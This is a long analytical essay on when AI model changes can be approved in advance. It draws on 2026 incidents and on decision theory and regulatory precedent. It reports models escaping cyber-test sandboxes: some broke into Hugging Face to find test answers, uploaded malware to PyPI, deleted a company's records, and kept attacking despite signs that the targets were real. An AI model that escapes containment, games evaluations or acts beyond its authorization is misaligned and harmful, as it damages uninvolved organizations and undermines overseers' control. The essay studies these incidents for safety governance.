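In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could carry out cyberattacks. It had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment, but the models got out and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the test's answers.

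The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions over roughly two and a half days between July 9 and 13. Even spread across all five dates, that averages about one action every 25 seconds.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to its own models on July 21. It said its security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact.

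A week later, OpenAI added that the models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In two of those accounts, the models had only read data. By then, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it.

### What Hugging Face could and could not undo

Deactivating the prototype prevented further harm but repaired nothing at Hugging Face. OpenAI was responsible for the change but could not reverse it because it had no authority over the damaged computers. Hugging Face had to do that, and could restore some things, compensate for others, and do nothing about the rest.

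| Effect | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised computers | Hugging Face rebuilt them and closed the weaknesses the models had used | Restored |
| Stolen credentials | Hugging Face canceled and replaced them | Compensated |
| Internal data that the models read | Nobody can reverse the disclosure | Permanent |
| Staff time spent on the response | Nobody can return it | Permanent |
| Lost trust | The companies published their findings and worked together on repairs | Permanent, though trust may recover |

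Even the rebuilt computers differed from the originals, because exact copies would have had the same weaknesses. Hugging Face couldn't be certain which credentials the models had seen, so as a precaution it began replacing more than those known to be stolen and advised its users to replace their access tokens too. If 100,000 users each spent five minutes on this, it would take them more than 8,000 hours in total.

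It was also hard to tell how much information the models had seen, and Hugging Face could repair only the damage it knew about. It found that the models had reached a limited set of internal datasets, and on July 16 it was still checking whether these included customer data. It found no tampering with its public models or published software. The commentator Dubach cautions that these findings don't prove that the models were unable to alter software or that they saw nothing else.

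Hugging Face brought in outside investigators, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and had teams working around the clock. Using AI to analyze the attack records took hours instead of days. The commercial models the company tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers, which is a good example of the defensive use that advocates of open release describe.

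Other OpenAI incidents had effects that nobody can fully reverse. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for its models accessing Australian government websites without authorization in June, during internal training and evaluation. It also admits that it should have responded better and sets out how it hopes to rebuild trust. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that more than 50 images from ChatGPT users appeared online.

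### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three cases of Claude models entering real organizations' systems, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August and examined the incidents further in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

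In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew about it. Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's did not have to break through a barrier. A reviewer reading the plan for either company's test would have seen an isolated experiment with nothing to undo.

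In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, which prevented further downloads. By then 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it, and the model had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

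In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It copied user data and deleted records. Whether anyone can restore those records depends on the company's backups, which Anthropic does not control.

Late discovery makes such repairs harder. The earliest of the first three incidents dates from April, but Anthropic did not notify the affected organizations until July 27. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can't use them in late July to recover a record that a model deleted in April. The fourth incident took place in January, seven months before Anthropic found it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI also took months to discover two incidents that it rated "critical".

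CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

A well-behaved model might limit the damage by stopping when it identifies its target as real, as Anthropic's internal research model did. But when Anthropic reran that model from points within the incident, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

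In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After these experiments, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic could not have run the experiments if it had deleted the models, which is a good reason to lock a dangerous model away, as OpenAI did, rather than delete it.

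### Reversible only while containment holds

These tests had effects that nobody could undo. A reviewer who looks only at model changes would never see the tests, because testing normally doesn't change weights, prompts or anyone's access.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both paid too little attention to such runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that before July its monitoring focused on the internal use and reinforcement learning of its leading models, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic spent much of the spring strengthening its security, but later concluded that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

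An experiment is reversible only while the model stays inside its sandbox, where engineers can discard everything it did. Once it gets out, recovery depends on which systems it reaches, how quickly their owners notice and what backups they have. A review therefore has to classify the run, including the model's tools, permissions and network connections, as well as any model the run will produce. Dubach similarly argues that the Hugging Face incident involved a whole agent system, because tools, permissions and monitoring shaped what the models could do.

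Suppose the research agent plans to test the tax model by having it fill in 500 tax returns. If the model works on a copy of the tax office's website inside a sandbox, engineers can delete the copy afterward, but on the real website a single submitted return could alter somebody's tax record. The weights and the task are the same in both cases, but only the sandbox version is safe to approve in advance.

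A reviewer also has to judge how likely containment is to fail. In its July review, Anthropic found unauthorized access in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If each run carried that risk independently, a developer that made 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one such failure. The true chance is probably lower because failures cluster, and four of the six runs were repeats of the same faulty test. However, six may be an undercount, because the July search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

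Past rates are also a poor guide to stronger models. A sandbox that has contained a weaker model for a year may not contain its successor, as OpenAI's prototype demonstrated. Approval for a sandbox should therefore apply only to models up to a stated level of ability. OpenAI now does something similar by basing safeguards on both the model and the type of work. In August it required the strictest security for all work involving Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might have critical cyberattack abilities, and for all cyber-related work with any model.

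### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of run before resuming it. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

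OpenAI said this work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The company also began monitoring far more of its runs, and estimated that monitoring a model's work takes about 20% as much computing power as the work itself. Developers would have to use that extra computing power on every run, including the vast majority in which nothing goes wrong.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20. OpenAI was training an agent to search the web, using a stored copy instead of the live internet. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company halted the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool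 use for its most capable models.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports in its headline that a kill switch failed. OpenAI now has Control Room, the central system described earlier for halting research models.

In October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models with tighter security and no internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models use a stored copy of the web. The agent in September was also supposed to be using a stored copy, so this measure works only if the barriers around it hold. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack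 those barriers. The models' findings included new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

### The cost to realism

Isolation has a drawback for safety testing, because a model may behave differently on the live internet. A stored web page can supply facts to a model that is learning to search, but it can't accept an order or publish a package. Developers can simulate services that do these things, but a capable model may notice that they are fake.

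Anthropic's follow-up tests support this objection. In a simulated version of a faulty test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the results to predict real-world behavior. Its pre-release audits had also failed to reveal misalignment this severe, which was discovered only because models had reached real systems.

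The owners of the outside systems had not agreed to take part. Giving a model internet access on purpose doesn't solve this problem either. Anthropic notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 such access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and to check before each one that the environment is sealed. If a test of an unreleased model needs access, Anthropic will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. It also wants prompts to include an instruction not to use the internet, instead of a claim that the model can't. This should make tests a little more realistic, because a false claim in the prompt will no longer give a model that finds a connection reason to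 think the connection is fake.

Developers can probably learn most of what a live test would reveal without using strangers' computers. Companies already hire security specialists to attack their systems under agreed limits, and a developer could arrange for a model to do the same. The systems' owner could take a full backup just before the test, use temporary passwords and keep an engineer on hand to restore the systems. A model might still get beyond the agreed target, so a person should review each live test before it starts.

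## The argument for limiting advance approval to reversible changes

The case for pre-approving only reversible changes has four steps:

1. A company makes more model changes than its people can carefully review.
2. If a reversible change turns out to be bad, the company can undo it once the fault appears.
3. If an irreversible change turns out to be bad, the company can't.
4. People should therefore spend their review time on irreversible changes, where a check beforehand is the only way to prevent lasting harm.

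The shortage of reviewers is hard to dispute at a company with 30,000 agents at work. People are more likely to disagree about whether a reviewer would have caught an error and whether undoing the change corrects it.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea goes back at least to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). As Sunstein recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Arrow and Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers, without yet knowing how much people will value the forest. If the officials keep it, they can still allow logging later, but if they allow logging now, they can't get the old forest back. Arrow and Fisher concluded that it is worth paying something to wait for better information, and that officials should count the lost choice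 as a cost of logging.

Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the prospect of learning more is a reason to put off an irreversible investment, even when waiting has a cost. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and they use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open.

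The agent's request to publish the tax model fits this pattern. The company doesn't know whether the model would help users forge receipts, but it might find out with a month of testing. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

Businesses face the same problem when they invest. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that firms usually can't recover the money they invest but can often delay spending it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* treats the chance to invest as an option. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to wait for more information, so it should add the value of waiting to the project's cost and not invest in a project that would otherwise only break even.

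In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma, which Genus and Stirling discuss in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car, which engineers could easily have redesigned in 1908, when nobody could have predicted its effects on air quality.

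Collingridge proposed favoring decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition, which requires more than reversibility. People must be able to discover the mistake "quickly and cheaply", and its costs must be small and removable quickly and at little expense. The prompt edit that led to six hours of dangerous advice doesn't meet this definition, even though it was reversible.

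Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, offered managers a simpler version in a letter to shareholders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), he described Type 1 decisions as "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" and compared them to one-way doors, and Type 2 decisions to two-way doors. He warned that large organizations tend to use the slow process meant for Type 1 decisions on Type 2 decisions. Business Insider quotes him blaming this habit for slowness, "unthoughtful risk aversion" and too little experimentation.

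Bezos defines Type 1 decisions as consequential as well as irreversible. In a later Amazon letter, his successor, Andy Jassy, similarly describes a two-way door as a decision the company can go back on with "few (if any) ramifications". The proposal for model changes leaves out these qualifications, so it is a bolder rule than the one Bezos and Jassy describe.

Shu and Wei (2026) apply the idea to AI in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. They argue that nobody can prove that a capable AI system will always be right, so people should keep making the decisions that would be very hard to reverse. They also argue that AI systems should not directly control critical resources, such as computing clusters and privileged passwords, or be able to expand their own permissions without outside approval.

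Shu and Wei prove a theorem that people stay in control if these limits hold, but this follows almost directly from assuming that only people can authorize the decisions that matter. They offer no data. But their additional limits are useful because they cover a case that a reversibility requirement misses. If an agent asks for permission to delete old checkpoints, an engineer could grant it and withdraw it a day later, so the change looks reversible. During that day, however, the agent could delete the checkpoints needed to undo many other changes.

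### A two-period example

A small calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a change to the tax model has a 90% chance of being good. A good change yields a benefit of 1 per month, a bad one causes a loss of L per month, and only two months count. Review takes the first month and reveals for certain whether the change is good. Without review, the company learns this at the end of the first month by using the changed model. It can then undo a bad change if the change is reversible, but otherwise must keep it for the second month.

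The expected values are:

Review first: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Adopt a reversible change at once: (0.9 − 0.1L) + 0.9 = 1.8 − 0.1L

Adopt an irreversible change at once: 2 × (0.9 − 0.1L) = 1.8 − 0.2L

| Monthly loss if the change is bad (L) | Reversible, adopted at once | Irreversible, adopted at once | Reviewed first | Which to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Neither |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Only the irreversible change |
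| 12 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.9 | Both |

When L is 5, the company should adopt the reversible change at once and review the irreversible one, which matches the proposal. The results also show what Dixit and Pindyck meant. A manager who only weighed gains against losses would approve the irreversible change because its expected value is positive, at 0.8, but approving it means giving up the chance to review it, which is worth 0.9.

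Learning from the review accounts for 0.5 of that 0.9. If the company waited a month and learned nothing, adopting the change in the second month would be worth only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. After an irreversible change, the review's findings would be worth nothing, because the company could no longer act on them.

The other two rows are counterexamples to the proposal. When L is 12, the company should review even the reversible change, because one month of harm outweighs the benefit of starting early. When L is 1, it can adopt even the irreversible change without review, as with the tiny tutorial model.

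In this example, reversibility determines whether a change needs review only when L is between 4.5 and 9. Below that range neither kind of change needs review, and above it both do. Severity is therefore a separate ground for review. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) similarly proposes one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones.

Severity matters even more when reviewers are scarce. Suppose the team has time to review only one change. Reviewing an irreversible change with L at 5 gains 0.1 compared with adopting it at once, while reviewing a reversible change with L at 12 gains 0.3, so the team should review the reversible one.

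The proposal does better when changes last longer. If a change would last n months instead of two, an irreversible one needs review whenever L is above 9/n. Over ten months, the limit is 0.9, so the irreversible change with L at 1 now narrowly needs review. The limit for a reversible change stays at 9 because the company undoes a bad one after the first month. People may use published weights for years, so even a mild monthly harm can justify a month of checking before a release.

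### Faults that nobody notices

So far the company always notices a bad change after a month. Suppose instead that it notices with probability q. If it doesn't notice, it leaves the bad change in place for the second month, and the value of adopting a reversible change at once becomes:

1.8 − 0.1L × (2 − q)

With L at 5, this is 1.8 − 0.5 × (2 − q). If the company always notices, the result is 1.3, as before. If it never notices, the result is 0.8, the same as for an irreversible change. Review is worth 0.9, so it is the better choice when q is below 0.2. The company should then treat the change as irreversible, even if it has kept a perfect copy of the old weights.

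The more harm a bad change does, the more reliably the company must detect it for immediate adoption to be worthwhile. With L at 8, the company must notice at least seven of every eight bad changes. It could probably expect to do this when bad changes cause crashes, but not when they cause subtly wrong advice about pensions. Poor detection is therefore another reason for review, separate from severity and irreversibility.

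### When the preference for flexibility can fail

The example offers only two choices, to adopt the change or wait. But many decisions are a matter of degree, such as how many outside researchers should receive a model's weights. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) worked out when the prospect of better information should lead people to commit less.

Let x be the size of the commitment today and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the beliefs a person will hold when making the next decision. J(x, ξ) is the expected value of committing x now and then making the best later choice given those beliefs. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J, meaning how much value a slightly larger commitment adds:

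- If the slope is a concave function of ξ, better information leads to a smaller commitment, or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is a convex function of ξ, better information leads to a larger commitment, or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

Better information spreads out the beliefs a reviewer may end up with. A reviewer who starts 90% confident that a change is good may become certain that it is good or certain that it is bad. The average of a concave function falls when its inputs spread out, so each extra bit of commitment becomes less attractive.

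The two-month example satisfies the all-or-nothing version of this condition. Let p be the probability that the change is good, and let L be 5. In the second month, an irreversible change the company has already made is worth p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5. A company that waited can make the change if that value is positive, or decline it and get 0. Having already committed is never an advantage in the second month, and it is a disadvantage whenever p turns out to be below 5/6. Epstein showed that for all-or-nothing choices, the prospect of better information always counts against the irreversible option.

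He found the same for some choices of degree. In one example, a planner decides how much farmland to turn into highway, and the change can't be undone. If the total benefit is the sum of the benefits in each period, a planner who expects better information never paves more land now than one who doesn't, and often paves less.

The preference for flexibility can fail in a savings problem. Suppose a person has $100 to spend over three years. Spending is irreversible because money already spent can't be saved. First-year savings keep their value, while second-year savings either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability.

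Epstein's result depends on α, which measures how much a person dislikes uneven spending. With α at 2, someone who will learn nothing before the second year's decision should save about $71.10 in the first year, while someone who will learn the return beforehand should save about $70.30. The information lets the second person plan the later years better, so they need to save less for them and can spend more in the first year, even though that spending is irreversible. If α is below 1, the information raises savings instead, and if α is exactly 1, it makes no difference.

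Epstein found another ambiguous case in a firm that buys equipment now and hires workers later, when it knows more about prices. The prospect of better information can lead the firm to buy more equipment or less, depending on how easily workers can replace equipment. Narain and colleagues reply that this is not really a failure. They show that in both cases the firm moves toward the choice that leaves it the widest range of possible output. If workers can easily replace equipment, a firm with little of it can still expand by hiring. If they can't, the firm needs extra equipment to expand.

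Narain and colleagues accept two real exceptions. One is the savings problem when the person strongly prefers even spending. The other requires an unusually shaped benefit function, which they consider unrealistic. A published version of this research, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), also concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are unwilling to shift benefits between periods.

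Approving a model change is usually a yes-or-no decision, so Epstein's exceptions do little to weaken the proposal. But the irreversibility effect only gives a company that expects to learn more a reason to be more cautious about irreversible changes. It doesn't show that reversible changes can skip review. The row with L at 12 is consistent with everything Epstein proved.

### Delay can also cause lasting harm

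One objection is that waiting for review can itself do irreversible harm. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strict demand for precaution rules out every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. His later essay gives an example from climate policy, where cutting fossil fuel use may lead countries to rely more on nuclear power, which can also cause irreversible harm.

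For the tax model, the clearest case is a security fix. If the fix waits a month for review, attackers may copy customers' files in the meantime. Suppose the fix is irreversible, L is 5, and waiting adds an expected permanent loss of 0.2. Review is then worth 0.7 instead of 0.9, so adopting the fix immediately, which is worth 0.8, is better.

The best reply is to count permanent losses from delay on the same scale as permanent losses from action. For most model changes, a month's delay loses only a month's benefit, which the example already includes. When delay is dangerous, the company may also have a reversible stopgap, such as switching off the tax model's web browsing while somebody reviews the permanent fix. The objection justifies an emergency procedure, but not pre-approval of irreversible changes in general.

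### Every act is irreversible in some respect

Sunstein also points out that time runs in only one direction, so every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. By this standard, no model change is reversible, because even a prompt edit in a sandbox uses computing time that nobody can recover.

A stated boundary deals with much of this problem, because the company has to restore only what lies inside it. But somebody has to decide where the boundary goes, and Sunstein's discussion suggests that people do this by asking which losses are serious. He notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions, while losing a large forest full of wildlife does. A company that leaves computing time outside the boundary and puts customers' health inside it has already judged which losses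 are serious, and it should make that judgment openly.

Sunstein distinguishes a second meaning of irreversibility, which option value doesn't capture. When people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they also mean that the species was unique and that its value is different in kind from money. Such losses are hard to express as a single number like L, though he doesn't claim they are infinitely bad. If a chatbot's medical advice contributes to somebody's death, a payment to the family doesn't undo the death, so a company may reasonably refuse to pre-approve changes that carry this risk, even when the expected values look favorable.

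### Easy rollback can make people careless

Engineers may check less carefully for mistakes they know they can undo. Bezos came close to recommending this in his next Amazon letter, where he asked of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" That attitude is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but it can lead people to make more of them.

In the example, 10% of changes are bad. If carelessness doubles this to 20%, then with L at 5, adopting a reversible change at once is worth (0.8 − 1) + 0.8 = 0.6, while reviewing it first is worth 0.8. Advance approval is worse than reviewing first once more than about one change in six is bad.

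A company can measure whether engineers check less when they know a change can be undone. It can count how many pre-approved changes it has to undo each month and return a class of changes to case-by-case review if the number rises. The count leaves out faults that nobody notices, so it is only as reliable as the company's detection. Review can also lead engineers to check less if they expect a colleague to catch their mistakes.

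A company can also lose the ability to undo a change even though nobody decided to make it permanent. Shu and Wei describe how organizations that rely on an AI system redesign their tools around its outputs, cut staff, and lose the skill to handle exceptions. As in Collingridge's dilemma, going back becomes more expensive each month, even if everyone regarded the original decision as provisional.

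Keeping changes reversible also costs money. Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it, because a developer that can't predict its mistakes can't tell whether they will justify the expense. The two-month example partly answers this. If L is 5, making an irreversible change reversible raises the value of the company's best choice from 0.9 to 1.3, so reversibility is worth up to 0.4. If L is 1, it raises the value only from 1.6 to 1.7. But the company needs an estimate of L to do this calculation, so Croy is right that reversibility can't replace prediction altogether.

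### Reviewers may miss the fault

The example also assumes that review reveals every bad change, but real reviewers miss many. OpenAI's staff examined the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release and launched it anyway. Shu and Wei warn that people who merely approve an AI system's proposals under time pressure keep only formal control.

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of bad changes and never reject a good one. With L at 5, reviewing the irreversible change is worth 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, slightly less than the 0.8 from adopting it at once. In the two-month example, reviewers must catch more than 80% of bad changes for review to be worthwhile.

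This looks like a serious problem for the proposal, but it depends heavily on the period being short. If the change would last ten months, adopting it at once is worth 4, while reviewing it first with the same 60% catch rate is worth 6.3. Even reviewers who caught only about 10% of bad changes would then be worth a month's delay, because the mistakes they prevented would have lasted a long time.

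For reversible changes, using the new model may reveal more than review does. Two papers study how fast society should adopt AI while it is still learning about the risks. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that learning about harms mainly through real use generally favors faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that adoption should be gradual, starting slowly and then speeding up. Both papers concern whole economies, so they give only loose guidance for a single model change.

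A company can combine the two ideas by trying a change on a few users first. For example, the reversible change with L at 12 was too harmful to adopt at once. If only 1% of users get it in the first month, the expected loss in that month is 0.003 and the total value is 0.897. This is almost as good as perfect review and takes none of the reviewers' time, but it works only if the company notices the fault in time.

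The fallibility of reviewers is also one of the best arguments for the proposal. Suppose, as before, that haste cuts the catch rate from 60% to 20%. In the ten-month example, a team that reviews only irreversible changes has time to review them carefully, which raises the value of each one from 4.5 to 6.3. The company gets this benefit only if it can safely take enough reversible changes out of the queue. To do that, it needs tests for severity and detection that don't require a person to study each change.

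## What other approval systems require before a change is pre-approved

Regulators in other fields also decide which changes can go ahead without a new review. Their rules for medical devices, nuclear plants and genetically modified organisms mostly limit a change's purpose, the risk it adds or the place where it happens, and advance approval rarely depends on whether the change can be undone.

### Medical devices

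In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorized medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Reapplying is slow for software that manufacturers retrain often. The U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer instead submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

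The current guidance for devices that use AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. It also sets the results that the new version must achieve.
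- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, both one by one and together.

In the December 2024 version of this guidance, the FDA gives a hypothetical example of a program in an intensive care unit that reads patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The false alarm rate must fall significantly, and the model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's.

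Suppose the original model detects 92% of emergencies and the allowed margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the new model detects at least 90%. If the new model detects 92% of 1,000 test emergencies, the margin of error is about 1.7 points. Its true sensitivity is probably at least 90.3%, so it passes. If it detects 92% of only 200 emergencies, the margin of error is about 3.8 points. Its true sensitivity could be as low as 88.2%, so it fails. A manufacturer that can't resolve such a failure has to record it and must not install the update. If the model passes, the manufacturer installs it, updates the label, tells users and documents the change.

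In a variation on the example, the retrained model can also predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer would need a new application to market this ability, because the plan didn't cover prediction. An engineer could restore the old software just as easily in either case, so reversibility can't explain why only one of the changes needs a new review.

The manufacturer also has to follow the method it promised. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different standard from the one in the plan for deciding which answers are correct. The company must submit a new application even though the plan listed the change.

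In the last of the guidance's nine example questions about monitoring, the FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, also lists rollback plans under monitoring in its summary of the August 2025 version of the guidance. The FDA therefore treats rollback as a precaution for updates that have already passed their tests. This makes sense for the intensive care program, because restoring the old model would not help a patient whose emergency the new one had missed.

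By law, the FDA can accept a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change". A manufacturer therefore can't win approval for an unsafe device by promising to fix it later. The law comes closer to rollback here because the manufacturer starts with a safe version it could return to, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to keep that version ready to reinstall.

The FDA also expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If each update's sensitivity only had to be within two percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could reduce it from 92% to 82%. An AI developer that pre-approves a long series of fine-tuning runs faces the same risk, and could test every new checkpoint against a fixed original.

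Regulators elsewhere are adopting similar plans. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, gives five principles. A plan should be bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and managed over the product's whole life. None of them requires that a change can be undone. The forum also expects most revisions to a plan to need new authorization, so a manufacturer can't simply expand the range of changes it is allowed to make.

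Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorized in the United States from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers could not identify the reasons, but one plausible reason is the work of specifying changes and tests in advance. That work would be even harder for a company whose research agents propose changes that nobody foresaw.

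### Nuclear plants

A US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report that describes its equipment and evaluates the accidents that could happen there. The operator can change the plant or its procedures without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as long as the change stays within limits set by a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* lists eight criteria, any one of which means that the operator needs a license amendment first. In substance, the operator needs one if the change would:

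- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already in the report, or in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the calculation methods on which the plant's safety case rests.

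The operator also needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications in its license. None of these conditions depends on whether the change can be undone. If a new valve setting made an accident noticeably more likely, the operator would need an amendment even if a worker could restore the old setting in a minute. The operator could permanently remove a piece of equipment without an amendment if the removal met none of these conditions.

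In comments on draft guidance published by the NRC, a reviewer suggested an example of a permissible change in which engineers move a safety calculation from a mainframe to a workstation and the results differ by less than 1%, within the calculation's margin of error. The regulation doesn't treat a modified method as a departure if its results are "essentially the same".

A minimal increase in harm is harder to define. In 1999, NRC staff proposed limiting each increase to 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory guideline, according to an advisory committee's comments to the agency. For example, if the calculated radiation dose from an accident is 15 rem and the guideline is 25, one change could add 1 rem. The gap would then be 9 rem, so the next change could add 0.9. Ten such changes would use up about 65% of the original gap, unless the operator first reached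 a second limit the staff proposed. The committee found too little justification for the 10% figure and wanted a fuller discussion of incremental changes.

The regulation makes such drift possible because it counts earlier changes as part of the updated safety report. An operator therefore compares each new change with the current plant, whereas the FDA also asks for a comparison with the original device.

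The regulation also covers tests and experiments. Covering them would be useful in a rule for AI, given the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026.

Operators must keep a written explanation of why each change needed no amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. This lets the NRC check the operators' judgment afterward, but AI agents could make many thousands of changes in two years. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that in June 2026 the NRC endorsed an industry method as an acceptable alternative to the criteria.

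### Genetically modified organisms

European Union law on genetically modified organisms comes closest to the proposal for AI models, because its rules change at roughly the point where recall becomes impossible. One directive covers contained use of modified microorganisms, such as work in a sealed laboratory. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) covers deliberate release, which means intentionally introducing a modified organism into the environment without specific containment measures to limit its contact with people and nature.

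The European Union warns in the directive's preamble that living organisms may reproduce and cross national borders, and that the effects "may be irreversible". Anyone planning a release must therefore have its risks assessed case by case, including indirect and delayed ones. The same reason for caution would apply equally well to published model weights.

The legal test for a deliberate release is containment, and reversibility is only part of the reason for that test. If a company planted ten modified trees that couldn't produce seeds or pollen, and could dig them up within an hour, this would still be a deliberate release, because the definition has no exception for organisms that are easy to recover.

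The European Union also requires release to proceed "step by step". Developers gradually reduce containment and increase scale, taking each step only if their evaluation of the earlier steps supports it. For example, a company might grow a modified potato in a sealed greenhouse, then on one small plot, then in several larger fields. Before selling the potato, the company must have tested it satisfactorily in the kinds of ecosystem it could affect.

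The tax model could follow a similar path from a sandbox to staff use, then to a hosted service, and finally to published weights. But starting small protects a developer less when what is released can copy itself or be copied. The directive's preamble applies its warning to organisms released in "large or small amounts", and a single download of a model's weights can be enough for the model to spread worldwide. A small field trial limits early damage and produces evidence, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the organism.

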